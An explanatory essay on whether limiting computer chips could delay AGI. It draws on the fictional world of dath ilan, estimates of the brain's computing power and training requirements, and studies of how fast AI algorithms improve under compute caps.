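# Whether restricting general-purpose computing hardware could delay AGI

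## What dath ilan does to its computers, and the question it raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers build AI systems by running enormous numbers of calculations on computer chips, so some people have proposed delaying AGI by restricting chips. They want more time mostly because they doubt that anyone yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Informed people disagree widely about whether limiting hardware would delay AGI, for how long, and with what downsides.

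A very thorough version of the policy exists in fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, invented dath ilan, a parallel Earth whose people coordinate far better than ours. He introduced it in a 2014 Tumblr post, "My April Fools Day Confession", whose narrator claims to be an average man from that world who found himself in Yudkowsky's body. According to the entry *dath ilan* on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, which Yudkowsky has helped to edit, the world has one billion inhabitants, an average IQ of 143 on Earth's scale and a single government. A group called the Keepers, who have much more rigorous training in reasoning, counterbalance the government and handle ideas that they consider too dangerous to spread.

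### What Yudkowsky wrote about the chips

The Confession contains very little about hardware. The narrator recalls that computing technology in dath ilan stalled about ten years before he came to Earth, and he is "reasonably certain" his world could have built faster chips if its "serious people" had thought it wise. Even in the story, nobody has told him that a limit on chips exists. He infers it after seeing how much further Earth's computers went. He reasons the same way about AGI. Nobody at home ever talked about advanced machine intelligence, nanotechnology or superviruses, and he finds the silence suspicious because he is sure the people in charge had enough imagination to think of these things.

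Yudkowsky later answered readers' questions in the same character. Asked about the parallel Earth's biggest problem, he said he would "assume" that it was AGI. His clues were the silence, computing progress that was slower than Earth's, and a general education that happened to have prepared him to reason about AGI as soon as someone mentioned it. In this answer, computing progress is relatively slow but not necessarily stalled.

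Yudkowsky's glowfic, fiction that several authors write together by posting turns in a thread, gives more of the background. In one passage, set a few generations before the time of a character named Thellim, the highest of the Keepers meets the nine Legislators in secret, and together they call a closed emergency session of the 324 Representatives. The Keeper tells them that the universe has turned out more dangerous than anyone had hoped. She says that several major technologies need to be controlled, slowed or halted, and that electronic surveillance has to become far more pervasive than anybody had considered allowing. She also says that about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, should appear to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project. She does not give her reasons, because explaining them before there are ways to stop the information spreading would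 add to the risk.

Readers usually take this as the moment when dath ilan learned of AGI, and they are very probably right. But in the speech, Yudkowsky mentions only "multiple major technologies", not AGI or computers. Some readers report that another of the stories explicitly describes a project that works on alignment and suppresses further progress in computers until it has succeeded. If so, that would explain the purpose of the stall, but not what the planners did to the chip-makers.

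There are reasons not to rely heavily on any single line. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* warns that the setting has changed over the years and that details in early threads may no longer hold. It also counts only one thread set even partly in dath ilan. Most of what readers know comes from characters who have landed elsewhere and are describing home to strangers. These characters may not know the reasons for what they describe, because the Keepers hide those reasons from ordinary dath ilani.

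Fan fiction has filled some of the gap. In Brennan's *dark ilan*, a Keeper explains that the main secret is how fast computers ought to improve, not that a thinking machine is possible. The speed is kept secret because ordinary people believe that computers improve slowly or not at all, and a look at history would correct them. Brennan's invention is no guide to Yudkowsky's intentions, but it does identify a practical problem, which is that people who know what normal progress looks like will notice when it stops.

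### Hardware as one part of a package

A stall in chip technology is hard to arrange in a market economy. A manufacturer that makes faster computers takes customers from its competitors, so improvement ends only if every manufacturer holds back, and many engineers would know about it. The Confession gives no mechanism, but a later character describes one that would fit. Dath ilan makes heavy use of prediction markets, in which people bet on how things will turn out. When the Keepers bet against a proposal, it usually does not happen, and they do not have to say why. In the character's example, the Keepers bid against a plan to teach ordinary children more computer science, and the only consequence they would specify was that people would later vote that the plan had been a bad idea.

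That example matters for the hardware question because having fewer trained programmers could also delay AGI, by leaving fewer people who might find better methods or stumble on AGI as an idea. The wiki entry describes a similar case from another field, in which the dath ilani counterpart of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before taking it to the government. Dath ilan therefore restricts machines, people and ideas at once, and watches its citizens closely enough to catch anyone who goes ahead alone. If AGI comes late there, nobody can tell how much of the delay is due to restricting chips.

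The story's happy ending doesn't help answer the question either. One character reports that prediction markets open to the Keepers put the chance of reviving the frozen dead at 97 percent, and Yudkowsky has confirmed to a reader that he takes this to mean dath ilan would almost certainly solve alignment. This is an author's judgement about a civilization he invented, and it depends on the whole civilization, including the fifth of its best minds who spend generations on the problem. A country that copied only the slow chips would be waiting without doing that research.

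The head Keeper's controls also come early, generations before the period of the stories, and so presumably before dath ilan has an AI industry to object to them or a large stock of chips to round up. Dath ilan still has useful automation, such as the self-driving electric cars in the wiki entry, which run in tunnels. It is too late to act that early on Earth, which already has billions of phones, laptops, consoles and servers, data centres full of chips designed for AI, and companies whose value depends on getting more of them. In his 2023 essay on policy for Earth, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called not for slow chips but for governments to shut down the large computer clusters on which companies refine their most powerful AI systems, with no exception for governments or militaries.

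### Compute, algorithms and the kinds of chip

Compute, short for computing power, can mean either an amount of computation or the speed of the hardware. FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure the amount, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers favour. At full speed, one H100 would take about 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would take less than two weeks. Real jobs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

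Developers use compute at two stages. They first train a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A shortage of chips can keep a developer from training a sufficiently capable model, or from running more than a few copies of it once it is trained.

AI also advances through algorithmic progress, as researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since some reference date. For example, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. A cap on hardware limits physical compute but does not directly limit algorithmic progress. It may slow that progress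 indirectly, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, and this experimental compute comes from the same stock of chips.

General-purpose hardware means chips that run any program, including those in phones, laptops, game consoles and ordinary servers. AI accelerators, such as the H100, are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The distinction is fairly new and blurry, because today's accelerators grew out of graphics chips for video games. The dath ilan narrator speaks of computing technology in general, so his world seems to have held back all of it. On Earth, most current rules cover accelerators but not laptops, which burdens the public much less but leaves a large amount of computing power outside the rules.

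### Four ways to hold back hardware

The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, how long they run, and the fraction of that time they spend doing useful work. The policies that people group together as "restricting compute" affect different factors.

A government can try to slow the improvement of chips, as dath ilan does, which limits the speed of each chip. But factories can keep making the old model, and a developer who buys twice as many chips gets twice the compute, though it spends more on hardware and electricity. Total compute can therefore keep growing without better chips, for as long as somebody will pay for it.

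A worldwide cap on the output of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, would close that route. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued for regulating fabs because they are few and expensive. A cap would burden everyone who wants a computer, unless it covered only accelerators.

Restrictions on buyers affect who gets the chips, but not the technology or how many are made. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chips that a Chinese company cannot buy may go to an American one instead, so such a rule can work as intended without changing the total number of chips in the world.

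Limits on use apply to chips that someone already owns. Yudkowsky's demand to shut down the large clusters is one example. Another is a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the operations in a training run or on the hardware that one party may link together. Several authors have proposed a worldwide cap. A limit on use can take effect much sooner than a limit on manufacture, which has to wait for existing chips to wear out, but it requires inspectors because the owners still have the machines.

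People often cite evidence about one of these measures when arguing about another. But even if American export rules have hindered Chinese developers, we can infer little from that about a worldwide halt to chip improvement. Nor can we infer much about a cap on training runs from a shortage of game consoles.

### How long a delay, and for whom

There are three broad views of what a limit would achieve. Some people expect a long delay, perhaps of decades. They point out that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that much of the progress in software came from learning to exploit faster machines. On this view, most other progress would stop if hardware stopped improving. Others expect a delay of a few years, because better algorithms will compensate on existing chips. A third group expects no delay,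 or a harmful one. They may think that present hardware already suffices for AGI and only an idea is missing, that unused capacity will build up behind the limit and produce a sudden jump when it ends (an overhang), or that the work will move to less careful developers.

These answers can differ widely even when everyone reasons correctly, as some invented numbers show. Let *G* be the gap between today's effective compute and what AGI needs, in factors of ten, and let *c* and *a* be the yearly growth of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, in the same units. If both keep growing at these rates, AGI arrives in *G*/(*c* + *a*) years. If physical compute freezes everywhere and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, AGI arrives in *G*/*a* years, and the delay is the difference.

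Suppose that the gap is a factor of 10,000, so that *G* is 4, and that hardware and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude per year. AGI is then four years away without the freeze and eight years away with it, a delay of four years. If the freeze also deprives researchers of experimental compute, and algorithmic growth drops to a tenth of an order of magnitude per year, AGI is forty years away. If algorithms keep their original pace but the gap is only a factor of ten, AGI is one year away without the freeze and two years away with it. With no gap, there is no delay. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the gap and how much algorithmic progress depends on hardware. The calculation also assumes a complete freeze that nobody evades, and no actual policy comes close to that.

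"Delay" can also mean slowing one country or postponing the first AGI anywhere, and a limit that binds only one country does the second only if that country is in the lead. If the leading country would build AGI in ten years and its nearest rival in twelve, a rule that sets the rival back five years doesn't change when AGI first arrives. Setting the leader back five years delays it by only two, because the rival then gets there first. People who want the leader to win the race can count the rule against the rival as a complete success, but it gains no time for people who share the dath ilani Keepers' worry, except perhaps if the leader feels safe enough to slow down.

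## How much hardware AGI might need, and how much already exists

A limit on hardware can delay AGI only if AGI requires more compute than developers already have. This gap is the *G* of the earlier calculation. Nobody can measure the requirement directly, because there is no agreed example of AGI. Most estimates start from the human brain, the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent.

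Running a trained system requires a certain computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, while training it requires a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP. The two need separate estimates because training can take far more computation than a single use of the system. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

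### What it takes to run a mind

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asks what computing speed would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better builder might need fewer.

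Carlsmith puts most weight on a count of the signals between brain cells, which he explains in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. His allowance for determining whether each neuron fires, 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. He guesses that learning fits within it too, and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

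Other methods give a rough check. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations per second. Recent neural-network models of the same tissue need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, cells or energy use, so retina-based estimates for the brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 operations per second. Physics also suggests a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that.

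Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that AI would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a machine, which are often the bottleneck.

His central estimate is about the speed of a single H100. In 2020 he could already point to Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that reached 4×10^17 FLOP/s. If that estimate is right, the world had hardware fast enough to run an AGI before the current AI boom but lacked the software. A stall in chip speeds that began in 2020 would then have come too late to keep hardware below the speed AGI needs.

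Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, is a different case. Gwern's argument for regulating fabs, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, is mainly about emulation. He cites a 2008 roadmap by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which puts the computing power needed at 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail the simulation needs. The lowest estimate assumes a heavily simplified model of each neuron, and the highest assumes a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules. By the projections he quotes, a supercomputer would reach the low figure in 2019 and the high one in 2111.

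A brain emulation copies what the original brain has already learned, so nearly all the hardware it needs is for running it. If that takes anything like 10^30 FLOP/s, a freeze on hardware would block emulation for a very long time. But Gwern adds that an AGI designed from scratch might need much less, because its designers could find efficient methods that evolution missed. He therefore expects a hardware slowdown to make emulation less likely to arrive first, which gives little reason to expect a long delay to the kind of AGI companies are trying to build.

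### Whether the brain is a good guide

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the brain is almost no guide to when AGI will arrive. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful, and he thinks the same is true of comparing their operations. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible, so some work that takes a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip very little.

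He is therefore confident that a builder who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses, though one who understood less might need far more. The hardware requirement falls as people learn more about making AI, but nobody can say by how much.

This is a strong objection to forecasts that derive a date for AGI from trends in computer speed. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who claims only that a certain speed would suffice with the right software, and who also thinks the considerations favouring lower figures are stronger. The speed that suffices to run an AGI is probably near that of a single H100, and the minimum may be well below it. Both arguments therefore imply that a hardware limit meant to make running even one AGI impossible would have to be extremely strict, and become stricter every year.

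Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, goes further in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He supposes that somebody already knows how to build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and has spent a few years making it efficient. He thinks there is then a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming card of January 2023 could run it. He reaches this by adjusting Carlsmith's count downwards, so that 10^14 FLOP/s becomes a conservative upper bound. The card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s. He also estimates that the brain stores no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, which is about 12 of the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

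In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a reader objects that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large grids of mostly nonzero numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any given moment, and graphics cards handle such sparse activity badly. Memory could be an even bigger problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. That matters only if an AI has to copy the synapses themselves and not just what the brain has learned, and nobody knows whether it does.

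The difference matters a great deal for enforcement, because inspectors might find a cluster of 1,250 data-centre chips but cannot find every gaming card. However, Byrnes's figure assumes that someone has already found the algorithm, and it doesn't include the compute people would use to find it.

### What it takes to train one

The best-known estimate of training compute comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. That is close enough to AGI for the purposes of this section, though the definitions differ slightly. The research organization Epoch AI has summarized her method.

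Cotra found several defensible estimates of how much computing it took to "train" the human brain, which she called biological anchors. One counts the computing a single brain does while growing up. Another counts all the computing nervous systems have done since they first evolved, for which she assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra's middle anchors describe an artificial neural network that does about as much computation as the brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how many parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, it has, and on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to them helped, which she called the effective horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while feedback for one that learns to run a company might take years. She considered horizons from one second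 to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and regarded this as her largest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | What Cotra used as the basis | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like activity, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
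| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all of these are much too low.

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, sustained for a billion seconds, gives a lifetime total of only 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's lifetime estimate was much higher because human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because a low figure implied that AI systems of the time should already have had a good chance of being transformative. She was right to doubt the 10^24 figure. Developers have since trained many models with more compute than that, and the early ones were plainly not AGI. With the methods they used, a machine learns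 much less from each operation than a child does.

But a method that learned as efficiently as a child would need far less hardware. At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s, a billion seconds of learning takes 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred H100s at full speed could do in 12 days. No limit on large training runs would cover a run that small. People have this scenario in mind when they say that present hardware already suffices and only an idea is missing. There is no direct evidence that such a method is close, though the brain shows that something like it is possible.

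Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra's framework held up well but that her median date of about 2050 now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. The essay also argues that the choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Its support for the anchors themselves is fairly thin and rests partly on a subjective sense of how far AI still has to go.

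The anchors still allow a rough estimate of the gap. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten reports that physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. After five years of that efficiency growth, a 2025 run is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor is about 250,000 times larger, so *G* is 5.4. If both trends continue, the gap closes in a little over five years. If training compute stopped growing in 2025 and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, closing it would take about eleven years, a delay of six. The same calculation gives a delay of about three years for the short-horizon anchor and thirteen for the evolution anchor.

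Under the lifetime anchor there is no gap, so a freeze would cause no delay. These numbers are not forecasts, but they show that the delay varies by only about ten years across estimates of the requirement from 10^32 to 10^41 FLOP, as long as algorithms keep improving at that rate.

### A world that stopped at 2004

A stall in hardware progress is much more effective if it begins early enough. Yudkowsky's story gives no Earth date for the level at which dath ilan's computers stopped, so 2004 is only an illustration here. The fastest supercomputer of late 2004, IBM's BlueGene/L, ran at about 7×10^13 FLOP/s. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP, which would have taken BlueGene/L about 140 years at full speed. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP would have taken it more than 200,000 years.

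The example assumes the later models' algorithms and a single machine. A rich country could build a hundred BlueGenes and train GPT-3 in about a year and a half, if it could keep them all running at full capacity. Even with a hundred machines, the larger run would take over 2,000 years. If chip speeds had stalled in 2004, training GPT-3 would have been possible but very expensive, while today's training runs would have required an impractical number of machines.

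Running GPT-3 takes far less computation than training it. The model has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. That is 3.5×10^11 FLOP, so BlueGene/L was fast enough for about 200 tokens per second. It also had enough memory to hold the model, which takes up about 350 gigabytes. BlueGene/L would have needed more than a century to train GPT-3, but even at a small fraction of full efficiency it could have generated text with it faster than most people read. The hardware limit that made training GPT-3 practically impossible in 2004 would therefore not have kept people from running the model if they had been given a finished copy.

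### What a limit begun now would leave in place

Companies already have both the chips and the finished models. Estimates based on chip sales put the world's stock of AI accelerators at more than ten million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and companies have added to it since. Ten million H100s have a combined speed of about 10^22 FLOP/s, enough in principle to repeat a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 14 hours. Nobody could use them all for one job, because they belong to many owners and sit in buildings with limited connections between them. But if chip production froze, the largest companies would still have enough hardware to repeat their biggest runs many times, and to make somewhat larger ones by running longer.

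The same stock could run ten million copies of an AGI that needs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or 100,000 copies at the top of his main range. He thinks AI is unlikely to need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, but if each copy needed that much, the whole world could run only ten. A cap on hardware production would then severely restrain AGI even after someone had trained it. If each copy needed only 10^15 FLOP/s, a cap would limit only the number of AGIs, which could still matter a lot for how quickly they changed the economy or sped up research.

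Gaming cards add to the existing stock of hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025, does about 10^14 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. This is more than the supercomputer BlueGene/L reached in 2004, though BlueGene/L's figure is for more precise 64-bit arithmetic. Scattered gaming cards are poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data and home internet connections are slow. They are much better at running a model that fits on one card. A rule that covers accelerators but not gaming cards can therefore restrict training models more than running them.

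Existing models weaken a new limit further. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a cap on future training runs doesn't erase it. Its owner can keep running it, adapt it to new tasks with far less compute than the original training took, or use its output to teach smaller models. Where a developer has published the parameters, anyone who downloaded them can do the same, and no government can be sure of recovering every copy. Models that write software and help with research can also help their owners find better algorithms.

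Developers have also learned to get better answers from a trained model by letting it compute for longer before it responds. Astral Codex Ten counts this as one of only two real breaks in the trends of modern AI, and dates it to around 2024. A cap on training operations would therefore leave developers one way to improve a model, unless the cap also covered the compute used to run it.

How much a hardware restriction could delay AGI depends on what today's models still lack. If AGI takes a much larger training run than any so far, a limit on training imposed now would still constrain developers, and existing models would only help them look for ways around it. If AGI instead takes a better way of using existing models, the training is already done, and only a limit on running those models could cause much delay. To return developers to an earlier starting point, a government would have to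 lock up or delete trained models as well as restrict chips, and it could do that only for models whose copies it could find.

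## How fast better algorithms erode a fixed limit

After a few years of algorithmic progress, a training run within a compute cap may produce a model that once required exceeding it. How soon that happens depends on how fast methods improve and whether they keep improving when researchers have less compute for experiments.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach the same test score in different years. If it took 9×10^23 FLOP one year and 3×10^23 FLOP the next, methods became three times as efficient. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

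Language models are harder to measure, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few tests stay useful for long. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate, roughly a factor of three a year, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, scored by how well each predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which a model's prediction error is *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The formula represents better methods as growth in *N* and *D*, each by a fixed percentage a year. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add up to the growth in effective compute.

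By this estimate, the compute needed for a given score halves every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they warn that they did not observe a gain that large in their data. They also found that growth in models and datasets explains 60 to 95 percent of the improvement over the period, which supports the view that limits on hardware would matter.

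The formula wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the 2024 study calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks the overall evidence points to several-fold gains each year.

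Individual tests are useful for only a short time, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them. They could put all 179 of their models on one scale because enough of the models had taken several of the same tests. They assumed that a model's capability is *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. They estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

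The factor of six comes from only twelve Meta models across three generations. Separate estimates for each generation are about 4, 5 and 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

On the same scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year with training compute held constant. If that is right, freezing training compute would roughly halve the speed of progress, as long as research continued at its old pace.

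### Catching up and getting ahead

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher recorded the least compute anyone had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmark tests. This minimum fell 16-fold a year for the median score. A weighted average across all the scores gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

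As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth as much training compute, and performed better. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year.

Some of his other results are hard to believe. The rate was only about 2 for one score and about 30,000 for another. The first model to reach the second score was Grok 3, for which xAI had used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms in general did not improve that much in a week.

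Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. He first thought the results depended on Grok 3 and one very large Meta model, but withdrew that point after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. Shah also thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and partly because newer models do more computing when they answer, which the training figures leave out. But he agrees that a factor of three is too low for catching up.

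Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model in September 2025 that took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later a developer could match its score with 20 times less training compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less. Scher's 80 percent interval for catch-up progress in general, 2-fold to 200-fold a year, is wide enough to include nearly every other estimate.

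Catching up is easier than getting ahead because a developer can learn from a model that already exists. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation would help a developer under a cap match existing models, but it wouldn't by itself help anyone surpass them.

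The estimates also differ in what they count as progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text. It omits post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Epoch AI reports that the first reasoning models improved results on some tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. All the studies also count better training data as algorithmic progress, and cleaner or artificially generated text may account for most of the recent gains. After considering all this, the author's best guess is that algorithms improve by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he says he might give different numbers on another day.

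### How long a cap would hold

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and developers want to match a 2025 run that used 5×10^26 FLOP. They would need methods 500 times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor *r* each year, this would take ln 500/ln *r* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years to match the larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 5.7 |
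| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.7 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.2 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 |

All these figures assume that the cap does not slow research. They also measure how long capped developers take to reach the 2025 level, which equals the delay to AGI only if a 2025-sized training run would have been enough for AGI. The catch-up rates are probably the right ones for this example, because developers could distil the large models of 2025, which would still exist.

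A lower rate is probably more appropriate for progress beyond today's best models, but even a moderate change in the rate has a large effect on the delay. The earlier calculation from Cotra's medium-horizon anchor assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and gave a delay of about six years. If they improve tenfold a year and the gap stays at 5.4 orders of magnitude, AGI arrives after 3.5 years without a freeze and 5.4 years with one, a delay of about two years. If past progress was also that fast, the gap is smaller and the delay is even shorter.

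A government could respond by lowering the cap, but if methods improve tenfold a year, it would have to cut the cap tenfold a year to keep the best legal model at the same level. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^21 after three years. A single H100 at full speed can do that much in 12 days, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips.

### What it costs to invent a better method

The table would be too pessimistic about caps if researchers needed a lot of compute to find better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tested this on 36 pre-training innovations. He chose techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their training.

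For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train all the models in the original publication, including those trained only for comparison. He also estimated the combined speed of the chips where the publication gave enough detail. The most famous entry is the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Training all the models in that paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. At full speed, one H100 could repeat that training in about 11 hours.

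Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways of dividing a training run among many chips. They produce the same model faster, so their inventors could test them with a short trial instead of training a whole model. These trials sometimes took a great many chips, though. For one 2021 technique, the researchers used hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

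Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps. Capping total operations at the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP in the example above is far looser than either of these. Among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue for which he could estimate the operations, a 2024 method of training models to predict several words at once took the most, at 3.85×10^23 FLOP. The cap would therefore have ruled out none of them.

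Ruling out half the innovations would not necessarily halve the rate of progress. A few innovations matter much more than the rest, and one of them, the transformer, could have been developed under both strict caps. Some of the innovations that a hardware cap would rule out, such as better ways to coordinate thousands of chips, would also be useless to a developer limited to eight.

But the compute used to develop new methods is growing. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett found that the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the cap in the example would then start to constrain researchers. The trend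 may overstate how much compute they need, because people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

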